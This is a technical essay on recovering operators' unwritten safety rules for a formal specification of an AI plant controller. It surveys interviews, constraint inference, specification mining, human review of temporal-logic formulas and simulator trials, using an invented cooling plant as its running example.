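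The computer scientist Paul Dourish made a broader objection in *Implications for Design* (2006). Reviewers in human-computer interaction had come to expect ethnographic papers to end with recommendations for designers. Dourish argued that this expectation treats ethnography as a way of collecting facts about users, ignores the analysis that makes sense of those facts, and lets designers decide what the research is for. A study might be more valuable for changing how people understand a problem than for any feature it suggests.

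An engineer could extract a rule from von Meier's research on remote switching, such as "pause for 30 seconds between switching steps". But the interviews also raised the question of whether faster switching was a good aim, a question that does not fit into a list of rules. Baumer and Silberman went further in *When the Implication Is Not to Design* (2011), where they argued that it is sometimes right to leave a technology out.

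Crabtree, Rodden, Tolmie and Button replied to this line of thinking in *Ethnography Considered Harmful* (2009). They worried that newer, more interpretive kinds of ethnography were losing touch with system design. The older workplace studies had helped designers because they described in detail how people organised their work.

Dourish's objection is a persuasive warning against judging fieldwork by the number of rules it produces. But once an engineer has decided to build a controller, someone has to extract formulas from the fieldwork, because a verifier can't use a better understanding of the problem unless it is written as formulas. A reasonable compromise is to attach the original observation and its purpose to each formula, so that a later engineer can tell whether the rule still applies.

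Interviews lose information in the same way. Hoffman gives an example from a project to build a planning program for US military airlifts. The interviewer asked how to avoid having too many large aircraft on the ground if an airport had only one loader. The expert suggested leaving an hour between aircraft, so that two would be less likely to need the loader at once. The researchers coded this as a rule to change the interval between flights if the number of aircraft on the ground needs restricting. The rule is a fair summary but omits both the hour and the loader, so a reader could not tell from it why an airport with two loaders might need a different interval.

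### How much the methods recover

Structured questions help people remember more. In the airway study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, surgeons who answered them recalled an average of 11 of the 26 steps they had left out, about 42 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt, because each surgeon answered the structured questions after giving an unprompted account.

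Interviewing more people also helps. Chao and Salvendy (1994) studied expert programmers and found that, for diagnosis, a single expert supplied at most 41 per cent of the relevant knowledge, while six experts together supplied 87 per cent. The corresponding figures were 53 and 88 per cent for debugging, and 29 and 62 per cent for interpretation. Each additional expert added roughly seven to nine percentage points on average.

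If the experts' omissions had been independent, six experts together could have covered up to 96, 99 and 87 per cent. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that experts tend to leave out the same things. At a plant, interviewing someone from another shift or a retired operator might therefore reveal more than interviewing the same crew again.

The choice of method is less clear. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, Chao compared interviews, thinking aloud and two indirect methods with 24 people. The indirect methods were repertory grids, in which experts describe how cases resemble or differ from each other, and induction, in which researchers derive rules from examples. The four methods did not differ significantly in the knowledge they obtained for diagnosis or interpretation. For debugging, interviews and induction did better than thinking aloud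 and repertory grids. Both indirect methods were quicker. With so few people spread across four methods, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

Clewley, Dodd and colleagues, in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, reviewed 20 studies published between 2013 and 2018, found no standard method that researchers agreed was best, and recommended combining several. Their plan for an AI agent to help train bomb disposal operators starts with documents and psychological theory, continues with interviews about real incidents, and ends with experts thinking aloud in simulated incidents. The simulations are meant to bring out "what-ifs", which the agent's designers need in order to link situations to actions. The paper does not test this sequence.

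The best-known meta-analysis of training based on cognitive task analysis, by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), found that trainees outperformed comparison groups by 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trainee would do better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group. This large effect is good evidence that the interviews uncover something useful.

But most of these studies measured how many steps people recalled or how well trainees performed, not the quality of a formal specification. A trainee can succeed after a course that omits the chiller's rest period, because a colleague will probably mention it before any damage. Counting steps is also a poor guide to safety. An interviewer who finds 49 of a plant's 50 unwritten rules scores 98 per cent, but the controller may still ruin the chiller if the missing rule is to rest it.

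A study by Christov and colleagues (2017), which Clewley's group included in its review, comes closer to what an engineer needs. It compared observation with four kinds of interview as ways to learn how hospital staff review chemotherapy plans and respond to exceptional situations, in enough detail to build a formal model. Each method had different strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers also recommended using more than one. A model of the steps is different from a list of what must never happen, so the study doesn't show how well these methods would produce such a list.

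These results also depend on choosing the right people. *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems* (Hoffman, 2023) describes a project to preserve the knowledge of retiring staff at American electricity companies. In a 2002 survey of 21 companies, 92 per cent of managers expected the loss of expertise to cause problems within five years, but only 30 per cent said their company had started planning to keep it. Managers chose interviewees who were the only expert on something important or who could handle rare events, such as repairing a unit that fails about once in ten years. They left out experts on equipment that the company was about to replace.

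This is a sensible way to save scarce knowledge, but it is less suitable for a safety specification, because every operator may know about the rest period without any manager considering it expertise. An engineer would also want to talk to ordinary members of each shift, including someone new enough to remember what surprised them.

### Interviews conducted by language models

Language models could make it affordable to interview everyone at a plant instead of three or four experts. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from a software system. In 33 simulated interviews, the chatbot made about as many interviewing mistakes as human interviewers, obtained a large share of the requirements, and adapted its questions well to earlier answers. Simulated interviews can test whether a chatbot asks about what a person is ready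 to say, but they can't test whether it would uncover a precaution that a real operator has stopped noticing.

A model can also assist a human interviewer. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) compared follow-up questions written by people with questions from GPT-4o. The model's questions were no worse in clarity, relevance or informativeness, and they were better than the human ones when the researchers gave the model a list of common interviewing mistakes to avoid. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so these results probably understate what a current system could do.

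A model could therefore help with interviews at the cooling plant. If an operator says "we start the standby when it gets warm", the model could suggest asking whether there are times when they wouldn't, which an interviewer busy taking notes might not think of. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats collecting knowledge and analysing it as separate phases. Models could also help with the analysis, for example by comparing what 30 operators said about the same pump.

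The largest trials show that models can interview at scale, but they also show the limits of interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that it had used its interviewing tool to ask 1,250 professionals how they use AI at work, in interviews of about 10 to 15 minutes. About 65 per cent described AI as mainly helping them with tasks, and 35 per cent as mainly doing tasks for them. Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with its model Claude found a nearly even split. The comparison does not directly test honesty, because the two groups were different and some people may have revised the AI's work after the conversation ended. Still, an engineer should expect this kind of difference between the work people describe and the work they do, and interviewing more people in the same way would not remove it.

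It is also unclear whether operators would be more open with a machine. Some might find it easier to admit a shortcut to a chatbot than to an engineer from head office. Others would reasonably ask who could read the transcript. If a company keeps a searchable record of every admitted departure from procedure, its operators may describe what the manual says instead of what they do.

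## Inferring unwritten rules from records of operation

Operators who won't admit to a practice, or no longer notice it, may still leave evidence of it in the plant's records. Control systems store time-stamped readings of temperature, pressure and flow. They also log events, and according to *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020), nearly all of these concern alarms, such as when one started and when an operator acknowledged it. With a year of such records from the invented cooling plant, an engineer could discover that nobody had restarted the standby chiller within 120 minutes of stopping it.

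But there are thousands of other things that nobody did at the plant that year, and most were not against any rule. The engineer needs a way to pick out the absences that require an explanation.

### Explaining what operators never do

Constraint inference uses records of what people did and did not do to estimate which restrictions they were obeying. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) proposed a method that later researchers have used as a starting point. The method begins with a model of how people would pursue a known goal, such as saving energy, if they had no hidden rules. It then looks for the extra rule that best explains how the records differ from the model's predictions.

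The model assumes that people usually choose actions that serve the goal well, but not always. Let *x* be one way an episode could unfold, and *R*(*x*) a score for how well it achieves the goal. The probability of *x* is then:

*P*(*x*) = exp(*R*(*x*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(*R*(*x*)) over everything that could happen in an episode, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a rule removes every *x* that breaks it, so *Z* becomes smaller and everything that remains becomes more likely. If the removed possibilities had a total probability of *q*, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − *q*) times as likely. For *n* independent episodes that all obey the rule, the likelihood of the whole record therefore rises by a factor of:

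(1/(1 − *q*))ⁿ

If one recorded episode breaks the rule, the likelihood is zero and the method rejects the rule. Among the rules that no episode breaks, the best candidate is the one with the largest *q*, because it forbids the behavior that is most probable under the model.

Suppose the cooling plant has records of 20 episodes in which the standby chiller stopped. Without the rest rule, the model predicts that in a fifth of such episodes the water will warm up and the operators will restart the chiller within two hours. The records contain no restarts that early. Adding the rule multiplies the likelihood of the records by (1/0.8)²⁰, or about 87.

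The ban on opening a valve in cold weather is much harder to detect. If operators without the ban would open the valve in only one episode in a thousand, 20 episodes without an opening raise the likelihood by 2 per cent. It would take about 4,460 such episodes to reach a factor of 87.

Scobee and Sastry's test had a similar result. They simulated 100 journeys across a nine-by-nine grid, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The method recovered several hidden restrictions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because few journeys between those corners would have included that move anyway. Missing a rule like this does no harm while people keep the same goal, but it could matter a great deal for a controller with a different goal, which may have a reason to open the valve.

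### Choosing which rules to consider

If the software can propose any combination of prohibitions, a ban on everything absent from the records will score highest. Scobee and Sastry discussed preventing this by limiting the search to a library of plausible rules or by penalising large sets of rules. In their tests, they added one simple rule at a time and stopped when the next one hardly improved the match between predictions and records.

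Some false rules will still get through. If operators are free to take an action and have a 0.2 probability of taking it in each episode, there is still a 1.2 per cent chance that it will not appear in 20 episodes. An engineer who tests 1,000 candidate rules of this kind should expect about 12 to look real by coincidence. Scobee and Sastry also treated all candidates as equally likely before seeing any data. If only one candidate in a hundred is a real restriction, a factor of 87 raises the probability that a particular candidate is real to about 47 per cent.

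They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned how people normally move from recordings of people crossing the empty space, then divided the floor into one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. This is a good result for so few people, but the recordings of the empty floor made the task easier, and a plant is unlikely to have comparable records from before its operators knew about the rest period.

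### Habits, preferences and rules

The factor of 87 does not show that a rule has anything to do with safety. Suppose the crew never switches cooling towers in the last hour of a shift, because they like to hand over a settled plant. If the model assigns such a switch a probability of 0.2 per shift and 20 shifts contain none, this habit also gets a factor of 87, because the calculation doesn't depend on what would have happened if somebody had switched the towers.

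Comparing people with different aims may help. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates the restrictions a group of experts share from each expert's own preferences. It predicted behaviour better than earlier methods on a standard grid-world test. At the cooling plant, a shared restriction becomes more plausible if a crew trying to save energy and a crew trying to keep the temperature steady both leave the chiller off for two hours. But crews who learned from the same supervisor may also share a pointless habit, which would produce the same records.

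If a model assumes the wrong goal, preferences can look like rules too. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, used real records from a Dow chemical plant to study what its production planners were trying to achieve. They took the constraints as known and inferred the goals, which is the reverse of constraint inference. They drew up a list of possible goals from an interview with a planner, then estimated the weight of each from past production plans. Avoiding stock shortages and keeping production cycles a consistent length carried the most weight. A planner who reviewed the results confirmed that they made practical sense.

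An engineer who assumed that Dow's planners only wanted to minimise the cost of holding stock might have taken their preference for consistent cycles as a strict rule. An engineer could make the same mistake with the chiller. Operators may avoid early restarts because each one causes a little wear, in which case an early restart is acceptable when the need is great. Or they may avoid them because a single one could destroy the compressor. Dixit and colleagues point out that the cost of wear is hard to quantify, so a model's goal may well leave it out.

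### Limits that depend on the equipment

Even when the records do reflect a real danger, the inferred rule may be stricter than a new controller needs. Suppose a tank fills by 2 per cent of its capacity every minute, and its inlet valve keeps letting water in at the full rate for ten minutes after operators start to close it. If they haven't started by the time the level passes 80 per cent, the tank will overflow. Careful operators always start earlier, so a constraint inference method would learn that the valve must not be left open above 80 per cent. The actual requirement is that the tank must not overflow. If the plant installs a valve that shuts in one minute, a controller can safely leave it open until the level reaches 98 per cent, and the learned limit becomes an excess rule.

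Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that under ideal conditions, constraint inference finds the states from which failure is inevitable for the system that produced the records, not the states in which failure has already happened. They confirmed this with simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each type of car. The inferred forbidden area closely matched the obstacle for an agile car but was noticeably larger for a sluggish one. A rule learned from slow equipment is therefore likely to be too cautious for faster equipment.

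The proof assumes that the demonstrations cover every safe state. The demonstrations in the experiment missed some, and Qadri and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to these gaps. The problem would probably be worse at a plant, because skilled operators keep the plant within a narrow range of conditions. Many safe conditions would never appear in the records, and the software could not distinguish them from forbidden ones.

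### Mining rules about order and time

Computer scientists have also developed specification mining, which searches for a formula, often in temporal logic, that fits examples of a system's behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) reviews these methods. In the standard version, an engineer supplies examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and the software looks for the shortest formula that is true of all the desired examples and none of the undesired ones. Without the preference for short formulas, the software could list every difference between the examples, which would be useless for judging new behaviour. One common method uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size one fits, then size two, and so on.

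Most plant records show acceptable operation, so there may be no examples of undesired operation. The shortest formula that fits the records is then "true", which permits everything. Some methods avoid this by looking for the strictest formula within a length limit that fits all the examples.

At the cooling plant, this would produce a rule that is slightly too strict. If the shortest recorded gap between stopping the chiller and restarting it is 130 minutes, the strictest rule that fits the records is a minimum rest of 130 minutes, although 120 is enough. One undesired example, such as a restart after 100 minutes that damaged the chiller, would help a little by ruling out minimum rests of 100 minutes or less, but any minimum above 100 and up to 130 minutes would still fit the records.

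A formula that specifies only the order of events could not separate these examples, because the chiller stops and then starts in both. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) addresses this by mining rules with time limits, and converts the search into an easier one without time limits. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) mines formulas in signal temporal logic by looking for the formula that best separates regular records from anomalous ones, so it needs both kinds. Neider and Roy note that collecting examples of undesired behaviour may be impossible or dangerous in safety-critical settings. A plant would not deliberately damage its compressors to produce such records.

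Mined rules can also seem more certain than the data support. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives medical examples of rules that software can extract from event logs, including "if Rev occurs, Exam must follow". A log can show that Exam always followed Rev, but treating that pattern as a requirement is an interpretation.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combined specification mining with constraint inference. One program generates formulas that the expert demonstrations satisfy but a learned controller's behaviour breaks. It alternates with a second program, which trains a new controller to do the task as well as possible without breaking the formula. In one simulated task, an agent had to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue areas until it reached a green one. From 20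 demonstrations, the method recovered a similar formula with limits of 0.205 and 0.267. Controllers that obeyed the recovered formula broke the true one in 1.3 per cent of runs.

Other tasks went less well. When the agent had to visit red, green and blue areas in that order, controllers that obeyed the recovered formula still broke the true rule in 18.5 per cent of runs. When a gripper had to insert a peg into a hole with an unfamiliar tilt, the trained controllers broke the true rule in 63.3 per cent of runs, although usually by small amounts. Competing methods generally did much worse. A real robot arm later inserted the peg at three new angles.

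These results show that software can recover fairly complicated temporal rules from a few dozen demonstrations. But Cho, Jang and Park gave every method the measurements that mattered to the true rule, such as the distance to each coloured area. An engineer at the cooling plant would not know in advance that water flow matters to the chiller's sensor. The demonstrations also came from simulated experts that always obeyed the rule, and real crews may not.

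### Tests on industrial records

Researchers have done much less work on real plants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control room operators, reports that few researchers have used stored records of operators' actions to predict errors or assess safety. It suggests this may be because of how plants record the data and why they originally collected them.

Public data sets are also less informative than their size suggests. *SRLR* (2025), which aims to detect cyberattacks by recovering the logic of automatic controllers, uses data from a scaled-down water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The data include 495,000 samples of normal operation, but these cover only seven days, so a decision that comes up once a day appears only about seven times.

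Operators' written journals may be more useful because they can include reasons, but a controller has to find the relevant entry. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested language-model agents with about 1.5 million characters of documents and operating journal from one industrial plant. The agents could search the journal but seldom did, and the largest model was almost the only one that found the lessons in it. When the researchers moved a lesson into a short summary of the plant's knowledge, every model used it. Putting the relevant journal entry directly into the prompt worked just as well. A precaution that an operator wrote down years ago may therefore have no effect on how an AI controller behaves.

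### Steps inferred from expert tutors' replies

Language models can also infer expertise from examples and describe it in ordinary language. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and summarised their response to a child's mistake as three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. They had also collected novice and expert tutors' written replies to the same mistakes.

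Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. One version had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one version without seeing any conversations and another that was based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

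In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 new mistakes. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Replies based on the steps from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than replies based on the experts' own three steps, and 0.72 points higher than replies without guidance. Limiting the model to three steps lowered the score by 0.09 points.

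The second study compared 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Each read one of the four sets of steps, or none, and then replied to five mistakes. This time the score was the average for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far their replies fell short of experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Participants | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
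| Three steps from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps from conversations, any number | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the conversations did significantly better than every alternative and beat the experts' own steps by 0.52 points. This is decent evidence that records of what experts do can contain useful information that their explanations leave out. Newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, produced broadly similar results in the first study, whereas an older and weaker model did worse with its own steps than with the experts'.

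The advantage was mostly in tone, however. Novices who read the steps from the conversations wrote much more caring replies than those who read the experts' steps (a difference of 0.82 points), but their replies were not significantly more useful. Presentation may explain part of this difference, because the experts' framework mentions encouragement only as one option in long menus, while GPT-4o's steps begin with it. In the first study, general teaching tips from university websites did about as well overall as the steps from the conversations, although the steps produced more useful replies.

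A language model scored the replies, which is a weakness, but eight experienced tutors rated 40 of them, and their overall ratings agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71). Agreement was lower for usefulness (0.54), the quality most relevant to a plant.

Tutoring by text is also an unusually favourable case. The tutor's work consists of the reply, and the transcript contains both that and nearly everything the tutor knew about the child's mistake. A plant's log may show that an operator left a chiller off, but not what the operator saw, heard or considered. GPT-4o could compare novice and expert replies to the same mistake, whereas a plant rarely has records of a novice and an expert handling the same fault. The study also measured average quality, which is a poor guide to whether one essential precaution is missing.

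### What the records leave out

Emergencies are usually missing from the records. If an event happens once every five years on average, a one-year log has about a 0.82 probability of not containing it. An engineer would need about 15 years of logs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example, and by then the plant may have replaced the equipment involved. A single example would also be weak evidence, because with *q* at 0.2 it raises the likelihood of a rule by a factor of only 1.25.

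Other precautions leave no trace in the data. The cooling plant's log records when the standby chiller starts, but not the phone call to the clinic a few minutes before, so no analysis of the log could recover the rule about calling first. Operators also respond to smells and sounds that the log doesn't record, such as hot insulation or the sound of low flow in the pipes. If an operator smelled hot insulation and shut down a pump, the log would contain only the shutdown, and the software might attribute it to whichever recorded reading changed at the time.

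Two hidden rules can also produce the same record. At minute 40, with low flow and a reading of 9.4 °C, the operators leave the chiller off. The reason might be that the chiller must stay off for a while after stopping, or that they know the sensor reads 1.5 °C too high. To tell which, an engineer needs episodes in which only one reason applies, such as a high reading at low flow long after the chiller last stopped. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes choosing new demonstrations to separate such explanations, since the existing ones may not do so. At a plant, this would probably mean setting up the missing case in a simulator.

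Harmful shortcuts in the records can mislead a mining method whether or not it tolerates exceptions. Scobee and Sastry's method rejects any rule that a recorded episode breaks, so one careless crew can make it reject a good rule. At Tokaimura, a record of what the workers did would have made it reject the written limit on uranium. Some of the methods that Neider and Roy review tolerate a small share of exceptions, so they would keep the chiller's rest rule if five episodes in a thousand included a careless early restart. But they would also dismiss five episodes in which operators deliberately restarted the chiller early to keep an operating theatre cool, and the resulting rule would forbid doing so. If every crew takes the same shortcut, the software will learn it as normal practice.

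The records seldom contain the reasons that would settle such cases. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes maintenance records that list the parts issued and their cost but rarely why a machine failed. If someone did record the reason, it might be in an optional note such as "grease nahi tha, brg jam", a mix of Hindi and English meaning that there was no grease and the bearing jammed. The system extracts causes from such notes where it can and otherwise generates questions for the technicians.

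## Checking a draft specification with operators

A draft specification based on interviews, observation and records still needs checking. The managers in the cooling trials could not list all their constraints in advance, but they could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable. Listing every constraint is harder because it means thinking through all the situations that might arise, including ones that nobody has had a reason to imagine. An engineer can therefore check the draft by showing operators what it would allow and asking whether they object.

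Operators' answers will be more reliable for situations they have met. In the sugar factory research, people did fairly well on such situations but no better than chance on new ones. Operators can also reason from their training, but their judgement of a familiar fault is still better evidence than their judgement of a combination of faults that none of them has seen.

### Reading the formulas directly

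Operators or plant engineers could instead read the formulas and look for mistakes. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could do this. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, that limited how one team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

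Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. They tended to approve specifications whether or not the specifications were sound. When a specification allowed the team to lose, which is the same kind of fault as a missing rule, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

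Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some in indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

A plain English version could even hide a missing rule from an experienced reader. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research in which computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when the formulas referred to real things. Likewise, an operator may read "start the standby chiller within five minutes" and approve the rule, assuming that the chiller has rested because no sensible person would start it otherwise.

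Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Fifty-five people took part in a simpler version of the game with only two possible answers. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. They scored 66 and 67 per cent, against 62 per cent for people who drew nothing, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Drawing the routes roughly doubled the time taken.

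One participant had a better idea, to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and look for a way it could do this within the rules. A reviewer at a plant could similarly ask how a controller could ruin the chiller without breaking any rule.

Most people in both experiments were new to the task and had no relevant experience to apply to a game on a grid. Training helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students who had taken classes in linear temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for sequences of separate steps, and researchers who had used it. The table shows how often their answers were wrong in the three main rounds.

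| Group | People | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". At the cooling plant, this would mean writing *stop* → G[0,120] ¬*start* without a G in front of the whole formula. The formula would then protect the chiller only after a stop at the first moment of the controller's operation.

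People did better when they had to decide whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Errors traceable to a misconception affected about 12 per cent of the 2021 students' answers on this task and 3 per cent of the researchers'. Operators reviewing a scenario would have an easier job in one respect, since they could compare it with what they know about the plant without reading the formula.

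Several aids may help engineers who have to read formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the list of known mistakes into an online course of exercises. Its roughly 254 users got 23 per cent of 2,261 questions wrong, most often because they assumed an "always" that was not there. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of the original sentence each part of a formula comes from, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows examples of what a formula means so that its writer can notice a mismatch and revise the formula. The researchers found the tool useful for their own formulas about dangerous driving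 situations.

These tools make it easier to see what a formula contains, but they are less likely to reveal a missing rule. If the chiller formula leaves out a rest period, an explanation of the formula would not normally mention one.

### Choosing between formulas by judging cases

Other researchers ask people to judge examples instead of reading formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK. A language model turns a written description into candidate formulas, usually about four. PICK then finds cases for which the candidates give different results and asks the user to accept or reject each case, or to answer "unsure".

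A candidate is eliminated after two votes against it, and it can win only if the user has accepted at least one case that it allows. In early trials with a different kind of formula, one vote was enough to eliminate a candidate, and many people accidentally eliminated all of them. Being able to end with no candidate is still useful, because that result warns the user that the description was unclear, the model misinterpreted it or the user's answers were inconsistent.

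With PICK, people new to temporal logic did as well as people trained in it. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, the median participant needed 8 judgements to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine.

Operators have little time, so the number of judgements they must make matters. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, reduce this number by choosing cases that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates whichever way the user answers. With 64 candidates, this takes about 6 judgements, whereas comparing them in pairs could take 63. Their tool, ARTEMIS, also tests one part of a requirement at a time, so each case involves fewer variables. For example, users decide whether a system should respond every time a limit is exceeded or only the first time, which an English sentence often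 leaves unclear.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) start from labelled examples instead of a written description. Their software lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes more than five million, and keeps those that agree with the answers so far. In tests, it found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. This took an average of 16 answers when any sequence of events was possible and 12 or 13 in simulated environments such as an office or a taxi route.

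Those tests used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, and the correct formula was always among the candidates. A real operator will make mistakes, and the correct formula may need a variable that nobody thought to include. When the software used a wrong hint to narrow the search, it found the correct formula in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs.

PICK and ARTEMIS have a more basic limitation for this purpose, because they choose between readings of a text. If every candidate translates the manual's sentence about the chiller, none will include the rest period. The operator can pick the best translation and still end up with a controller that restarts the chiller too soon.

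### A review at the cooling plant

To find a missing rule, the engineer has to let operators object to behaviour that every candidate specification allows. Software can generate behaviours that the draft allows or forbids, and the engineer can present them to the operators as events at the plant. The operators say whether each one is acceptable and why, and the engineer revises the draft and repeats the process.

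Suppose the draft contains only the manual's five-minute rule for readings above 9 °C. The engineer might show an operator this scenario:

"The standby chiller stopped at 14:20. At 15:00 the flow is low and the supply reading is 9.4 °C. The controller starts the standby chiller at 15:04."

The operator objects that the chiller has not rested long enough and that the reading is too high at low flow. Either reason alone would rule out a start, so the engineer tests them separately with two more scenarios. One has the same reading at 15:00 but with normal flow. The other has the same reading at low flow, but at 17:00, when the chiller has rested for 160 minutes. The operator rejects a start in both, which confirms that the specification needs both corrections. Plant records might never contain these two cases, but the engineer can write them in a minute.

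The draft forbids the next scenario. The flow is normal, the reading reaches 9.4 °C at 15:00, and the controller leaves the chiller off and asks two office buildings to use less cooling. The operator says the crew would do the same, so the five-minute deadline is an excess rule in this situation.

After the engineer has corrected both problems, the software generates a start that seems harmless, in which the chiller is fully rested and the water really is too warm. The operator asks, "Who phoned the clinic?" The draft has no variable for the call, so the software could not have generated separate scenarios with and without it. A form with boxes for "accept" and "reject" would also have missed this question, since the operator might have assumed that someone had phoned, and ticked "accept".

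Asking an open question about each scenario therefore helps. Roy and Huang's software has a list of such questions, including whether anything required is missing and whether anything happens in the wrong order or too often. The engineer should keep every scenario with its verdict and test each new draft against all of them, because a correction can easily undo an earlier one.

The choice of scenarios largely determines what the review finds. Random ones are a poor choice. If a draft and an operator agree on *P* random scenarios in a row, then with confidence 1 − δ they disagree on at most this share of all scenarios from the same source:

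ln(1/δ) / *P*

If operators agree with the draft specification in all 60 scenarios they are shown, the disagreement rate is at most 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Agreement in all of 300 scenarios lowers that limit to 1 per cent. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so if each scenario represents one decision, a 1 per cent rate still means about three disagreements a day.

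In Roy and Huang's simulated environments, 60 random tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed only 21. The formulas that went undetected gave the wrong answer in at most 0.2 per cent of runs. But some mistakes do more harm than others, and at a plant a rare one might destroy the compressor.

The controller itself is a better source of scenarios. The engineer can run it in a simulator under the draft rules and show operators the cheapest behaviour it finds, since this is what it would try to do at the real plant. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating cases that only just satisfy a formula, such as a restart exactly 120 minutes after a stop. The engineer can also look for behaviour that the draft allows but never appears in years of records.

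Reviewers may approve too much, as Siu's participants did. To measure this, the engineer can mix in some scenarios with known faults. If operators miss a quarter of these, they have probably missed many of the unknown faults too. Operators from different shifts should also answer separately before they discuss a scenario, because one confident answer could otherwise hide a disagreement about the plant's practice.

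### Simulators, trial runs without control and overrides

Written scenarios leave out the sounds, displays and time pressure that operators respond to. In a training simulator, a crew can watch the controller handle a fault and stop the simulation when they become uneasy. The engineer then asks what made them uneasy, while they still remember it. Some of their reactions will be to things they would never have listed, such as how fast the controller moves from one step to the next.

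Engineers can also replay records of real incidents, giving the controller the readings from the day and comparing its choices with the crew's. The comparison is valid only until the first choice that differs. If the crew left the chiller off and the controller would have started it, the temperatures recorded after that moment don't show what would have happened under the controller. A simulator can estimate that, but only as accurately as its model allows.

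The next stage is to connect the controller to live readings without letting it control anything. It records what it would have done, and the crew runs the plant as usual. If 5 per cent of its 288 daily decisions differ from the crew's, there will be about 14 differences a day to review, many of them similar. In each case, a rule might be missing, the controller's choice might be better, the difference might be harmless, or the crew might have had information that the controller lacked.

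This method covers ordinary days well, including practices that no designer would have thought to simulate. But the crew keeps returning the plant to its usual condition, so the controller never reaches the states that its own decisions would have led to. In the cooling trials, the controller raised the water temperature to its limit. A trial run of this kind would have recorded the decision to do so, but not its effects.

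Once the controller is in charge, operators' overrides provide evidence about the specification. If an operator stops an action that the specification allowed, a rule may be missing. If an operator does something that the specification forbade the controller to do, a rule may be too strict. But an override can also come from habit or a mistaken belief, like the operator's worry about the scaffold beside the boiler.

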